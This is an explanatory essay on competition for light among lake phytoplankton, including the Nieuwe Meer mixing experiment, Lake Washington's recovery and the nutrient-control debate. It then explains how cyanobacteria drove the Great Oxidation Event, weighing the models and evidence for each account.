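*Light-limited growth and competition for light in well-mixed aquatic environments* (1994), by Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing, predicts which species wins when only light is in short supply. As a species multiplies, it absorbs more light and less reaches the bottom, until its growth only just replaces its losses. The light reaching the bottom at that point is the species' critical light intensity, and the species with the lowest critical light intensity should exclude all the others. This is the counterpart of Tilman's rule for nutrients.

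Suppose the light at a lake's surface is 500 units, and species A can persist until the light at the bottom falls to 5 units, species B until it falls to 10. If B is alone in the lake, it leaves 10 units at the bottom. That is more than A needs, so a few cells of A can multiply, darkening the water until only 5 units reach the bottom and B declines. If A is there first, B cannot become established.

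The light at the bottom matters even to cells near the top, because the water keeps carrying every cell up and down. For a given surface light, the bottom light determines the whole range of brightness that a cell passes through. If growth levels off in bright light in the usual way, the growth rate per cell is

g = p × ln[(H + I₀)/(H + I₁)] / ln(I₀/I₁) − m

where I₀ and I₁ are the light at the surface and the bottom, p is the maximum growth rate, H is the light at which growth reaches half of p, and m is the loss rate.

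With invented values of p = 1 a day and H = 50 for A, p = 1.2 a day and H = 109 for B, and m = 0.5 a day for both, the critical intensities are 5 for A and about 10 for B. B grows faster in bright, clear water, at 0.49 a day against 0.41 for A. But once A has reduced the bottom light to 5, B shrinks by about 6% a day, or more than 500-fold over a hundred days. A can therefore nearly exclude B within one long summer, before the change of season that Hutchinson thought would interrupt the process.

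In *Competition for Light Between Phytoplankton Species*, Huisman, Jonker and colleagues (1999) tested the rule on two green algae and two cyanobacteria. They used glass vessels five centimetres deep, with plenty of nutrients and a stream of air bubbles to keep the water mixed. They first grew each species alone and estimated its critical light intensity in two ways, by measuring the light that came through the culture and by fitting the model to the species' growth. Then they grew the species together.

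| Species | Critical light, measured | Critical light, fitted | Species it displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chlorella* (green alga) | 2.75 | 1.80 | All three others |
| *Microcystis* | 2.85 | 2.30 | *Aphanizomenon*, *Scenedesmus* |
| *Aphanizomenon* (cyanobacterium) | 2.44 | 2.64 | *Scenedesmus* |
| *Scenedesmus* (green alga) | 6.49 | 5.71 | None |

The fitted values correctly predicted the results of all six contests. The direct measurements ranked *Aphanizomenon* first, which would have predicted the wrong result in two of them. Huisman and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the species absorbing different colours of light. The experiment is good evidence for the rule, but three of the species had such similar values that predicting their order depended on the model.

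Differences in pigment can also let competitors coexist. In laboratory cultures, red-pigmented cyanobacteria win in green light and green-pigmented ones win in red light, but the two persist together in white light.

*Chlorella* outcompeted *Microcystis* in these vessels, so *Microcystis* does not succeed in lakes by being the best competitor in well-mixed water. The strain in the experiment came from Nieuwe Meer, a lake in Amsterdam where *Microcystis* dominated almost every summer during the 1980s.

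### Stirring a whole lake

Nieuwe Meer covers 1.3 square kilometres and is 18 metres deep on average. Its blooms stank and used up the oxygen in the water when they died. The local water authority could not cut the nutrients much, because the lake is open to Amsterdam's canals and to a basin that stores water from nearby farmland. In 1993 it laid seven perforated tubes just above the lake bed and began pumping air through them to stir the water. Diatoms, which are algae with glassy shells, and green algae replaced *Microcystis*. According to *Changes in Turbulent Mixing Shift Competition for Light Between Phytoplankton Species* (Huisman, Sharples and colleagues, 2004), these two groups had dominated every summer since.

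To measure how the bubbles affected the water, the researchers had the air switched off from 19 July to 7 August 2002. Within ten days, a warm layer about five metres deep had formed, and the algae had gathered in the top 2.5 metres. Fine-scale temperature readings showed that eddies mixed the water vertically at an average rate of 0.17 square centimetres per second without the air and 5.1 with it, a thirtyfold difference.

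Huisman and colleagues put these rates into a model of competition for light. In the model, *Microcystis* floats upwards at about 50 centimetres an hour, while the diatoms and green algae sink at 5 centimetres an hour but have a maximum growth rate about six times as high. In calm water, the simulated *Microcystis* gathers at the surface and absorbs nearly all the light within a metre, so the algae below it decline. In stirred water, it spreads through the top ten metres and spends much of its time in near-darkness, where it grows less efficiently than its competitors. The advantage shifts from *Microcystis* to its competitors at a mixing rate of about 3.4, which is between the two measured values.

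*Microcystis* needs about 36 hours to float up through 18 metres of water. At the measured rates, mixing would carry a cell that far in roughly 220 days without the bubbles and 7 days with them. In the model, *Microcystis* wins if mixing takes more than about seven times as long as floating. The ratio was almost 150 without the bubbles and about 5 with them.

The model also predicts that diatoms and green algae could have bloomed in the calm lake if *Microcystis* had been absent. They could tolerate the other conditions there, but not the shade from *Microcystis*. Coexistence is possible only within a narrow range of mixing rates.

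The evidence that stirring ended the dominance of *Microcystis* is strong, though it comes from comparing years before and after 1993, with no untreated lake as a control. The 2002 test measured water movement rather than changes in species. The evidence that competition for light explains the whole shift is weaker, because the stirred lake was only a little past the predicted threshold and mixing rates varied about fivefold around their average. The laboratory ranking also did not fully hold in the lake, since *Microcystis* displaced *Scenedesmus* in the laboratory but other species of *Scenedesmus* were among the winners in the stirred lake.

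### How blooms end

Most blooms collapse without air pumps. *Cell Death in Cyanobacteria* lists cooler weather, stronger wind, the mixing of warm and cold layers, grazers, fungi and viruses among the causes. A bloom can also run out of nutrients, including those its cells have stored. Laboratory experiments have identified at least ten kinds of stress that seem to make *Microcystis* cells destroy themselves. But biologists know much less about what ends blooms than about what starts them.

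Viruses can kill large numbers of cyanobacteria and may hasten a bloom's collapse. The bursting cells can also release toxins, so the end of a bloom may endanger drinking water. *Mitomycin C eliminates cyanobacterial transcription without detectable prophage induction* (2025) mentions a possible link between viruses and the 2014 Toledo water crisis.

The same study treated a Lake Erie bloom with mitomycin C, a drug that often activates dormant viruses in bacterial cells, and detected no activation. But the drug also shut down gene activity in the cyanobacteria, and a virus needs a working cell to multiply, so the test does not rule out dormant viruses.

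Viruses may sometimes help a bloom. *Ecology and molecular biology of bloom-forming cyanobacteria* describes work in China's Three Gorges Reservoir, where viruses killed competing algae and released nutrients from other bacteria, which apparently helped cyanobacteria. It also describes a bay where viruses that infect cyanobacteria were abundant for years but showed little gene activity, so counting viruses is a poor way to tell whether they are about to end a bloom.

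### Many strains in a bloom of one species

A bloom that looks uniform under a microscope can contain many competing strains. Song and colleagues describe a comparison of 23 *Microcystis* strains. Together the strains had 22,009 gene families, but only 1,660 were common to all of them, which is less than half the number of genes in a single strain. Another analysis divided *Microcystis* into 15 probable species based on their genes.

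Some of the differences affect which strain dominates. Certain strains have a bicarbonate pump that works well when carbon is scarce, others have one suited to plentiful carbon, and some have both. A bloom that uses up the carbon in the water may therefore favour different strains as it grows. *Tracking putative Microcystis viruses and virus-host associations across distinct phases* (2025) notes that *Microcystis* strains replace one another over time.

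Viruses could help maintain this variety of strains if each virus infects only some of them and spreads most easily through the common ones. Janzen and Connell explained the variety of tropical trees in a similar way. *Microcystis* could then crowd out diatoms and green algae without any single strain taking over.

### Lakes that stay murky after nutrients fall

In some shallow lakes, cyanobacteria dominate for years, and cutting the nutrient supply has little effect at first. The dominant species are usually filamentous, growing in long threads, and do well in dim light throughout the water. Stirring the water therefore helps their competitors less than it did in Nieuwe Meer.

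Scheffer, Rinaldi and Mur (1994), in *On the Dominance of Filamentous Blue-Green Algae in Shallow Lakes*, proposed that filamentous cyanobacteria dominate by creating shade that favors them. They compete best in low light, and they make the water murkier per unit of phosphorus than other algae do. Scheffer, Rinaldi and colleagues (1997) published a later version of the argument in *Ecology*.

An invented example shows how this could produce hysteresis. Suppose cyanobacteria outcompete other algae whenever the water's murkiness is above 120. Other algae add 1 unit of murkiness for each unit of phosphorus, and cyanobacteria add 1.6. As a clear lake gains phosphorus, the other algae dominate until phosphorus reaches 120. Then cyanobacteria take over, and murkiness jumps to 192. If phosphorus then falls to 100, murkiness is still 160 and the cyanobacteria stay. They lose their advantage only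 when phosphorus drops below 75. Between 75 and 120, whichever group is already dominant remains so.

Scheffer and colleagues inferred that a brief disturbance, such as flushing the lake with clear water, might end the cyanobacteria's dominance where a modest cut in nutrients fails. Flushing could remove enough cyanobacteria to let in light, and their competitors could then keep the water clear. In Huisman and Weissing's model, by contrast, the same species wins from any starting point, because light is the only limiting resource.

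Records from two Dutch lakes fit the idea of hysteresis. *Cyanobacterial dominance in the lakes Veluwemeer and Wolderwijd, The Netherlands* reports that, from 1969 to 1996, filamentous cyanobacteria made up nearly all the summer algae when total phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre and virtually disappeared at 0.05 or less. Between those levels, their dominance could be high or low.

The intermediate range does not show that shade from the cyanobacteria was the cause. Murky lakes also lose the rooted plants that hold down mud, and bottom-feeding fish stir it up. Either process could keep a lake dark after phosphorus falls, which would favor shade-tolerant cyanobacteria even if they had not caused the darkness.

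### The recovery of Lake Washington

Lake Washington, a deep lake beside Seattle, received growing amounts of treated sewage between 1941 and 1963. In 1955, scientists found a conspicuous population of the filamentous cyanobacterium *Oscillatoria rubescens* there. The same species had appeared in many Swiss lakes as they began to deteriorate. The zoologist W. T. Edmondson linked algal growth in Lake Washington to phosphorus in the sewage and predicted that the lake would recover if the sewage stopped.

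The region built more than 100 miles of sewers to carry the waste elsewhere, and the last effluent entered the lake in February 1968. King County's *Lake Washington Story* reports that phosphorus fell from 70 parts per billion to about 16. In 1964 people could see as little as 30 inches (0.76 metres) into the water. They could see 10 feet (3 metres) in 1968 and 17 to 20 feet (5 to 6 metres) in later years. A Swiss lake scientist had bet Edmondson that the lake would take many more years to recover than Edmondson predicted. In *Sixty years of Lake Washington* (1994), Edmondson recalls winning the bet in 1971, when the water became clearer than it had been in 1950.

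*Oscillatoria* declined but did not disappear until 1976. That year *Daphnia* suddenly became abundant, at more than 40 per litre, and the lake cleared more than the fall in phosphorus could explain. *Oscillatoria* filaments clog the feeding apparatus of *Daphnia*, so their decline probably let *Daphnia* multiply. One of its main predators, a small shrimp, had also become scarce, apparently because the longfin smelt, a fish, had become more numerous. Edmondson traced the increase in smelt to flood-control work on a river where they breed.

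A flood in 1972 supports part of Scheffer's argument. Muddy water darkened Lake Washington just as algae were starting their spring growth. Diatoms declined sharply, and *Oscillatoria* became almost three times as dense as the year before.

Still, Lake Washington recovered much faster than the theory of hysteresis might suggest. But the theory concerns shallow lakes, and Lake Washington is deep. The sewage also stopped before conditions had become as bad as they might have. Edmondson had no identical lake to leave untreated, so he compared it with similar lakes elsewhere. A sediment core gives some independent support. WALPA, a lake protection association in Washington State, reported in 2022 that phosphorus and fossil pigments in the core followed the recorded decline and recovery.

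### Phosphorus alone, or nitrogen too

Lake Washington is often used to argue for controlling phosphorus, but the new sewers removed the nitrogen in the sewage as well. Zürichsee in Switzerland is clearer evidence. Engineers there used an iron compound to remove phosphate from the effluent, and Edmondson says this limited the algae.

Ecologists broadly agree that reducing phosphorus helps, but disagree about whether to pay for removing nitrogen as well. Some cyanobacteria, including *Aphanizomenon*, can fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas from the air into a usable form. Removing nitrogen from a lake might therefore just replace one bloom with another.

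David Schindler and colleagues tested this in Lake 227, a small lake in Ontario. They began adding nitrogen and phosphorus in 1969, reduced the nitrogen in 1975 and added only phosphorus from 1990. Nitrogen-fixing cyanobacteria became abundant, and in 2008 Schindler's team reported that the lake was still producing large amounts of algae. Thad Scott and Mark McCarthy replied in 2010 that nitrogen fixation had not made up for all the missing nitrogen, and that the lake was becoming short of it.

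Supporters of controlling both nutrients also point out that *Microcystis* cannot fix nitrogen. It stores phosphorus, and phosphorus can keep leaking from lake mud for decades after sewage stops entering the lake. Where that happens, removing nitrogen might weaken a *Microcystis* bloom sooner than cutting phosphorus would. Nitrogen that leaves the lake can also feed algae on the coast.

Lake 227 is strong evidence that cutting nitrogen alone is a bad strategy. It is weaker evidence about cutting both, because Schindler's team added phosphorus throughout. A better test would reduce phosphorus in a group of similar lakes, reduce nitrogen as well in half of them, and follow them long enough to see whether nitrogen-fixing species move in.

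### Whether warming is making blooms worse

Warmer air strengthens the layering of lakes in summer, which favours cyanobacteria that float. Rising temperatures may also let blooms start at lower nutrient levels, so a cut in nutrients that would once have prevented them may no longer be enough.

*Cyanobacterial blooms* (Huisman, Codd and colleagues, 2018) concludes that blooms are becoming more frequent, larger and longer-lasting worldwide. *Harmful algal blooms in inland waters* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that algal blooms of all kinds were 44% more common in the 2010s than in the 2000s, with the rise concentrated in Asia and Africa. The 2025 study of *Microcystis* viruses also describes blooms of *M. aeruginosa* as increasing and attributes this to climate change and nutrients, but it relies on earlier research for both claims.

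Local trends vary widely. Song and colleagues cite one study that found blooms had become more frequent in 68% of 71 large lakes, and another that found no widespread worsening across hundreds of lakes in the United States. This pattern seems easier to explain if warming matters most where nutrients are also plentiful or increasing, because we would expect warming alone to worsen blooms in more of the American lakes.

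## How oxygen-producing photosynthesis changed the atmosphere

Ancient cyanobacteria changed the air of the whole planet, and the change has lasted for more than two billion years. A bloom of cyanobacteria can also darken a lake and make it more alkaline, but these effects fade after the bloom dies. For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the atmosphere contained almost no free oxygen. Oxygen began to build up about 2.4 billion years ago, and geologists call its lasting rise the Great Oxidation Event.

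### Water as a source of electrons

Photosynthesis uses light and electrons to turn carbon dioxide into organic matter. The earliest photosynthesisers got their electrons from substances in limited supply. Bacteria that photosynthesise this way still use hydrogen gas, hydrogen sulfide, other forms of sulfur and dissolved iron, according to *Anoxygenic photosynthesis and the delayed oxygenation of Earth's atmosphere* (Ozaki, Thompson and colleagues, 2019). Dissolved iron would have been the most widely available of these on the early Earth.

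Cyanobacteria can take electrons from water instead:

CO₂ + H₂O + light → CH₂O + O₂

Here CH₂O stands for organic matter, and the oxygen is a waste product. Because water is almost everywhere, many researchers have assumed that the first cyanobacteria had an enormous advantage and quickly dominated.

Using water as an electron source let cyanobacteria live where the other sources had run out, but it may not have made them better competitors elsewhere. *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues, 2021) points out that the older kinds of photosynthesiser dominate today in places that have light but no oxygen. Taking electrons from water probably takes a cell more energy than taking them from iron or sulfide, and sulfide can also block the water-splitting machinery. Some cyanobacteria switch to using sulfide when it is available.

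### One origin, with a disputed date

Every known organism that makes oxygen by photosynthesis is a cyanobacterium, or an alga or plant whose chloroplasts descend from cyanobacteria. The simplest explanation is that the ability evolved once, in an ancestor of today's cyanobacteria. However, if another lineage also evolved the ability to split water and then died out, the genomes of living organisms would hold no trace of it.

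Biologists estimate when oxygen-producing photosynthesis arose by counting genetic differences between living species and converting them into time, using fossils of known age to set the rate. The closest living relatives of cyanobacteria do not photosynthesise, so the ability probably arose after the two groups split and before the last common ancestor of today's photosynthetic cyanobacteria. *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* dates the split to about 3.0 billion years ago and that ancestor to about 2.5 billion years ago. An earlier study, *A genomic timescale of prokaryote evolution*, also favoured a late origin, shortly before the Great Oxidation Event.

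Some rock evidence points to an earlier date. Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues (2023), in *An evolutionary timescale for Bacteria calibrated using the Great Oxidation Event*, accept isotopic signs of free oxygen in South African ironstone about 3.2 billion years old. Alcott and Poulton describe patches of oxygenated ocean several hundred million years before the event. But *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* notes that researchers still dispute the early "whiffs" of oxygen.

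Two other kinds of evidence for an early origin have weakened. Stromatolites, layered mounds in rock, go back about 3.5 billion years, and cyanobacteria dominate the ones that grow today. But according to *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life*, ancient stromatolites could form without oxygen-producing cyanobacteria, and some may not have needed living things at all. Geologists also once relied on fatty molecules called 2-methylhopanes, found in rocks 2.7 billion years old, as evidence of an early origin. *Genetics re-establish the utility of 2-methylhopanes as cyanobacterial biomarkers* concludes that these molecules could in principle help date the first oxygen, but only if someone finds rocks that are older than the Great Oxidation Event and have not been altered too much by heat.

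The gap between the first oxygen production and the Great Oxidation Event could thus be as long as 900 million years or fairly short. A long delay may not have happened, and so may not need a theory to explain it, although even the late estimates for the start of oxygen production allow a delay of 100 million years or more.

### The oxygen budget

Photosynthesis adds oxygen to the air only if the oxygen and the organic matter it produces stay apart. Respiration recombines them into carbon dioxide and water, leaving no extra oxygen. Before the event, microbes probably fermented much of the organic matter instead and released methane. Chemical reactions in the air then used up two molecules of oxygen for every molecule of methane, so again no oxygen was left over.

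Photosynthesis leaves a surplus of oxygen when sediment buries organic matter before anything can consume it, which happens to only about a thousandth of the organic matter produced. Other substances then react with the surplus and use it up: hydrogen and other gases from volcanoes, dissolved iron from hot springs on the sea floor, and organic matter in old rocks exposed by erosion.

Suppose photosynthesis makes 1,000 units of oxygen a year and sediment buries organic matter equivalent to one unit. The rest of the organic matter decays or is eaten and respired, which uses up the other 999 units. If volcanoes and hot springs release enough material each year to consume two units, oxygen cannot build up, even though cyanobacteria make 500 times that amount. Oxygen begins to accumulate only if volcanoes and hot springs release too little material to consume one unit, or if burial rises above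 two.

Earth also slowly loses hydrogen from the top of its atmosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks up methane there, and some of its hydrogen escapes to space. That hydrogen can never react with oxygen again, so over many millions of years its loss leaves the planet more oxidised.

Geologists have proposed changes in both the production and the removal of oxygen. Olejarz and colleagues mention a shift towards volcanoes on land, whose gases consume less oxygen, and cooler hot springs that released less iron. They also mention a shortage of nickel in the sea, which would have held back methane-producing microbes.

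*Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* supports a change in production instead. It reports that phosphate in carbonate rocks from many parts of the world rose and fell with carbon isotopes that track the burial of organic matter. In its simulations, temporary increases in phosphorus could reproduce this pattern. The correlation alone does not show whether phosphorus or oxygen rose first, because oxygen in the air may speed up the weathering that releases phosphorus from rocks.

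### How sulfur records the change

The best evidence for when oxygen built up in the atmosphere comes from sulfur, which has four stable isotopes. Most chemical and biological processes sort isotopes by mass, so the proportion of sulfur-33 changes by about half as much as that of sulfur-34. Rocks older than about 2.45 billion years often don't follow this pattern.

Ultraviolet light acting on volcanic sulfur gases can produce such anomalies in air with almost no oxygen. Oxygen keeps the anomalies from reaching the rocks by forming ozone, which screens out much of the ultraviolet light, and by converting the different sulfur compounds into sulfate, which blends their signals together.

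Goldblatt, Lenton and Watson (2006), in *Bistability of atmospheric oxygen and the Great Oxidation*, take the anomalies to mean that oxygen was below a hundred-thousandth of today's level (below about two molecules per million molecules of air). They note that the anomalies are absent from samples 2.33 billion years old or younger. Other rocks also provide evidence that oxygen rose. River deposits from before the event contain grains of pyrite and uraninite, minerals that break down when exposed to oxygen, while later deposits do not. Iron-stained red sediments and sulfate salts become common only afterwards.

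A few late sulfur anomalies may have come from older rocks, so an anomaly does not always mean that the air lacked oxygen when the rock formed. *Constraining the rise of oxygen with oxygen isotopes* found clear anomalies in barium sulfate less than 2.31 billion years old from Western Australia. Chemical evidence suggests that rainwater had washed this sulfur out of older rocks on land when the air already contained oxygen.

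### Two stable levels of oxygen

Goldblatt and colleagues argued that, once cyanobacteria were making oxygen, the same planet could have either a little oxygen or a lot. Their model finds the levels at which the supply of oxygen to the air equals its loss to reactions with methane. In simplified form, the balance is

QN = W(r/s)^0.7

N is the oxygen that photosynthesis makes, minus what the photosynthesisers respire. Q is the fraction of this that reaches the air before other organisms use it. On the right, r is the supply of iron and similar material from inside the Earth, and s is the rate at which methane's hydrogen escapes to space, so r/s is the amount of methane in the air. W measures how readily methane and oxygen react, which depends on the oxygen level.

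The two stable levels come from the way W changes. When oxygen is very low, adding more speeds up its reaction with methane, which brings the level back down. But at around 0.002% of today's level, an ozone layer begins to form. It blocks some of the ultraviolet light that splits water vapour in the lower atmosphere into the reactive fragments that attack methane. With fewer of these fragments, oxygen lasts longer and accumulates, which thickens the ozone layer further.

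Living things eventually stop the rise in oxygen. Bacteria that eat methane become effective at about 0.02% of today's oxygen level, and organisms that breathe oxygen at about 1%, which lowers Q. The model therefore has one stable range below 0.001% of today's level and another above 0.5%. For some values of N and r, oxygen can settle in either range, depending on the planet's history.

In one simulation, Goldblatt and colleagues cut r to a quarter of its earlier value. Methane eventually falls from about 80 parts per million to about 20, which slows oxygen loss at any given oxygen level by roughly 60%. Only the high-oxygen state then remains, and the switch to it takes about 150,000 years. In another simulation, r stays the same and a 3% rise in productivity is enough to cause the switch. Reversing the switch would require a much larger increase in r than the decrease that caused it, and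 would take 3 to 7 million years.

This explains how cyanobacteria could produce plenty of oxygen for hundreds of millions of years without changing the air much. But the simulations assume that the ancient sea was as productive, or nearly as productive, as the modern one, and they would need changing if cyanobacteria were scarce. The 3% trigger is also hard to test, because its effect on carbon isotopes would be smaller than the normal variation in the record.

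### The rise was not steady

Later evidence suggests that oxygen fell back to its earlier level, perhaps several times. Goldblatt and colleagues had thought that it never did, and that this resistance to reversal might explain why. In *A 200-million-year delay in permanent atmospheric oxygenation* (2021), Poulton, Bekker and Cumming combined sulfur isotopes with measurements of iron and carbon in South African marine sediments that span two ice ages. They found that oxygen was still rising and falling after 2.32 billion years ago, when many geologists had thought the change was already permanent.

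On their account, oxygen first rose above a hundred-thousandth of today's level about 2.43 billion years ago, then moved back and forth across that threshold for some 200 million years. Oxygen stayed above the threshold from about 2.22 billion years ago.

Goldblatt's model allows for reversals, since several could fit within 200 million years even if each took 3 to 7 million years. But each would have needed a large disturbance, and repeated reversals suggest that the high-oxygen state was less stable at first than the model implies. The ice ages may be part of the explanation, because Poulton and colleagues link the swings in oxygen to changes in climate and ocean chemistry.

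Even after oxygen became a permanent part of the atmosphere, its level remained low by modern standards. Gregory (2021) cites estimates of about 1% to 40% of today's level for the period that followed. *Versatile cyanobacteria control the timing and extent of sulfide production* gives a lower range, 0.01% to 10%, for about a billion years.

### Competition between cyanobacteria and older photosynthesisers

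Goldblatt's model takes productive cyanobacteria for granted. Olejarz and colleagues instead asked when cyanobacteria could have become common in an ocean that older photosynthesisers already occupied. In their model, both kinds need phosphate, and only the older kind needs dissolved iron, which stands in for all the scarce electron sources. A few cyanobacteria always survive in refuges such as lakes and rivers, and some of them drift into the sea. Leaving out the small number of migrants, the equations are

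dx₁/dt = x₁y₁y₂ − x₁

dx₂/dt = cx₂y₂ − x₂

dy₁/dt = f₁ − y₁ − x₁y₁y₂ − y₁z

dy₂/dt = f₂ − y₂ − x₁y₁y₂ − x₂y₂

dz/dt = ax₂y₂ − bz − y₁z

There are x₁ older photosynthesisers and x₂ cyanobacteria. The levels of iron, phosphate and oxygen are y₁, y₂ and z, and iron and phosphate enter the sea at rates f₁ and f₂. Cyanobacteria reproduce at a rate that depends on c and release oxygen at a rate that depends on a. Geological processes remove oxygen at rate b. The units are arbitrary, so the remaining rates can all equal 1.

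Cyanobacteria increase when rare if cy₂ is greater than 1, so they need a phosphate level above 1/c. This is their R* in Tilman's sense. When the older photosynthesisers have the sea to themselves, they grow until y₁y₂ = 1. They also use iron and phosphate in equal amounts, so y₁ − y₂ = f₁ − f₂. At the tipping point, y₂ is 1/c and y₁ is therefore c, which means that cyanobacteria cannot invade as long as

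f₁ − f₂ > c − 1/c

Olejarz and colleagues ran simulations with c = 10 and f₂ = 80, where cyanobacteria need a phosphate level of 0.1 to spread. At an iron supply of 100, the older photosynthesisers keep phosphate down to 0.05, and cyanobacteria die out except for migrants. As the iron supply falls, the older photosynthesisers leave more phosphate unused. When the supply reaches 89.9, phosphate rises to 0.1 and cyanobacteria begin to spread.

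As cyanobacteria spread, their oxygen rusts the dissolved iron that older photosynthesisers need. Once cyanobacteria hold phosphate at 0.1, the older photosynthesisers can increase only if the iron level is above 10. Whether oxygen keeps iron below that level depends on how fast geological processes remove the oxygen. The thresholds below are for a = 10.

| | Slower oxygen removal (b = 80) | Faster oxygen removal (b = 100) |
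|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria can invade if iron supply is | below 89.9 | below 89.9 |
| Older photosynthesisers can invade if iron supply is | above 98.8 | above 82.6 |
| Between the two thresholds | Whichever is abundant keeps the other out | Both persist |
| Transition as iron supply falls | Sudden | Gradual |

With slower removal and an iron supply of 95, abundant older photosynthesisers keep phosphate at about 0.07, too low for cyanobacteria, while abundant cyanobacteria keep iron at about 9.6, too low for the older photosynthesisers. Whichever group is established first therefore excludes the other. This priority effect produces hysteresis like that in some shallow lakes. Once cyanobacteria have taken over at an iron supply of 89.9, the supply has to rise above 98.8 before the older photosynthesisers can return. With faster removal, the two groups coexist over a range of iron supplies,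 and the change is reversible. The boundary between sudden and gradual change is b = c(a − 1), which is 90 in this example.

The condition for cyanobacteria to invade does not depend on how much oxygen each cell releases (a) or how quickly rocks and gases absorb it (b), because scarce cyanobacteria make too little oxygen for either rate to matter much. Changes in a or b can set off the transition only if enough cyanobacteria keep arriving from their refuges. Olejarz and colleagues therefore think a falling supply of iron, a rising supply of phosphate, or both are more likely triggers. Both changes would fit a planet whose interior was cooling and whose continents were emerging from the sea.

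The model gives a good reason why a major innovation might remain rare for a long time, but it cannot predict when the event should have happened. Nobody has measured f₁ or f₂ for the ancient sea in the model's units, so the timescale has to come from geology. The assumption that cyanobacteria were weak competitors is based on living species, whose ancestors may have been different. Olejarz and colleagues checked that their main results hold when bacterial growth has an upper limit and when the model tracks organic carbon.

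The model also treats the sea as a single, well-mixed body of water. According to Olejarz and colleagues, Ozaki's team argued that iron-using photosynthesisers lived in dim light below the cyanobacteria and intercepted nutrients rising from deep water. That would have held cyanobacteria back for longer. The model leaves out the ozone layer and methane, which are central to Goldblatt's model. Both theories could be right, with competition determining how much oxygen entered the air and ozone helping to determine how much stayed there.

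### Whether oxygen caused a mass extinction

Popular accounts often describe the event as one of the greatest mass extinctions in history. An article in Grist, for example, calls oxygen a poison that killed "countless species of bacteria" and adds that a global ice age then threatened nearly everything else.

Parts of this are plausible. Oxygen damages cells without defences against it, and in Goldblatt's model the fall in methane would have cooled the planet by an estimated 4–9 °C, perhaps enough to set off a severe ice age. But there is no count of species from before and after. Bacteria seldom leave identifiable fossils, and the genomes of living bacteria come only from lineages that survived. If ninety-nine of a group's hundred species died out, its family tree today could look just like that of a group that never had more than one.

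Anaerobes, which live without oxygen, survived in large numbers and still live in mud, in deep water without oxygen and in the guts of animals. Davín and colleagues estimated in a 2023 preprint that 38 of the 49 major groups of bacteria they studied had anaerobic ancestors. All these groups have members alive today, some still anaerobic and others now able to use oxygen. The slow and uneven rise of oxygen would have helped, because bacteria that divide in days or weeks had many millions of years to adapt or retreat.

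Some bacteria may have used oxygen long before the Great Oxidation Event. In *A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation*, the later version of the same work, Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues (2025) inferred that an ancestor of cyanobacteria could probably use oxygen before the event, and possibly before it could produce it. The University of Bristol's *Scientists use the Great Oxidation Event and how organisms adapted to it* reports that at least three lineages used oxygen early, the first nearly 900 million years before the event.

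Davín and colleagues used an indirect method in the preprint. They trained a computer program to predict from a bacterium's genes whether it can grow in oxygen, and it was more than 95% accurate for living species. They then estimated which genes the ancestors of 1,007 bacteria had carried and ran the program on those. They counted 84 switches to using oxygen, 16 of them before the event. Bristol's lower figure suggests that the number of early switches depends a good deal on the details of the analysis.

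Davín and colleagues also built in an assumption that oxygen users are unlikely to be older than the event, though strong enough evidence could override it. Their finding that most switches to oxygen use came afterwards is therefore partly a result of that assumption. They checked the assumption against gene exchanges, which can happen only between species alive at the same time. A family tree dated with the assumption fitted the histories of 4,731 gene families better than one dated without it. Philip Hugenholtz, a co-author of the study, told The Scientist (*Aerobic Bacteria May Predate Earth's Oxygen Boom*) that he would like to see it repeated on more data.

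The strongest genetic hint of extinction is that oxygen users branched into new lineages faster than anaerobes after the event. In the preprint, Davín and colleagues attribute this partly to new habitats for oxygen users and partly to the extinction of anaerobes whose habitats had shrunk and broken up. But new habitats alone could produce a similar pattern. It is reasonable to think that many anaerobes lost most of their range and that some species disappeared, but no direct evidence supports the claim that most species died out.

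### The later fall in productivity

News coverage has sometimes linked the mass-extinction story to a separate finding about productivity, the amount of living matter that photosynthesis produces. Hodgskiss, Crockford and colleagues (2019), in *A productivity collapse to end Earth's Great Oxidation*, estimated that productivity fell by more than 80% at the end of the period of high oxygen, roughly 2.05 billion years ago. That was nearly 400 million years after oxygen first rose, too late to be the immediate poisoning that popular accounts describe.

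Researchers analysed nine samples of barite, a sulfate mineral, from the Belcher Islands in Canada's Hudson Bay. Reactions involving ozone and carbon dioxide high in the atmosphere leave oxygen gas slightly short of the isotope oxygen-17. Photosynthesis adds oxygen without this shortage, which reduces the shortage in the air overall. When pyrite weathers on land, some oxygen from the air ends up in sulfate, which can preserve the shortage in rock. The barite had a larger shortage of oxygen-17 than even today's air, which suggests that photosynthesis was adding much less oxygen than it does today.

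The size of the signal also depends on how much carbon dioxide and oxygen the air held, and neither is well known for that time. The age of the sulfate is uncertain too. Hodgskiss and colleagues favour about 2.02 billion years, but could not easily rule out sulfate from seawater roughly 90 million years younger. The estimate of an 80% fall also depends on an assumption about how productive the sea was beforehand, and geologists disagree about whether the earlier carbon-isotope record reflects the whole ocean or only local conditions.

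Hodgskiss and colleagues attribute the fall to a shortage of nutrients such as phosphorus. In a post about the study, *Uncovering a decline in Earth's adolescent biosphere*, one of the researchers suggests that the reduction may have been more severe than the great extinctions of later periods. This compares a fall in the production of living matter with a loss of species. A sea can produce far less living matter without losing any species if every population shrinks, and the barite doesn't show how many species there were.

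### How cyanobacteria were dominant

Cyanobacteria became dominant mainly by changing the conditions in which everything else lived, though they also replaced some competitors. *Granick revisited* describes how cyanobacteria could colonise all shallow waters, while older photosynthesisers were kept out of the surface layers by oxygen and the loss of their electron sources. The older bacteria survived in deeper water or in the lower layers of microbial mats, using the light that cyanobacteria let through. Their retreat may have been slow. *Versatile cyanobacteria* cites models in which photosynthesisers using sulfide or iron continued to compete with cyanobacteria long after the Great Oxidation Event, which might help to explain why oxygen stayed low for another billion years.

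Oxygen also made new ways of living possible. Breathing it releases much more energy from food than fermentation does, and genes for using it spread widely between distantly related bacteria. *Oxygenation of Earth's atmosphere induced metabolic and ecologic transformations* reports at least 68 such transfers for a single group of oxygen-using enzymes. Many of the organisms that gained these genes kept the ability to live without oxygen. *Oxygen Reductases in Alphaproteobacterial Genomes* finds enzymes for living with and without oxygen in many Alphaproteobacteria, the group of bacteria that gave rise to mitochondria, the oxygen-using parts of our cells.

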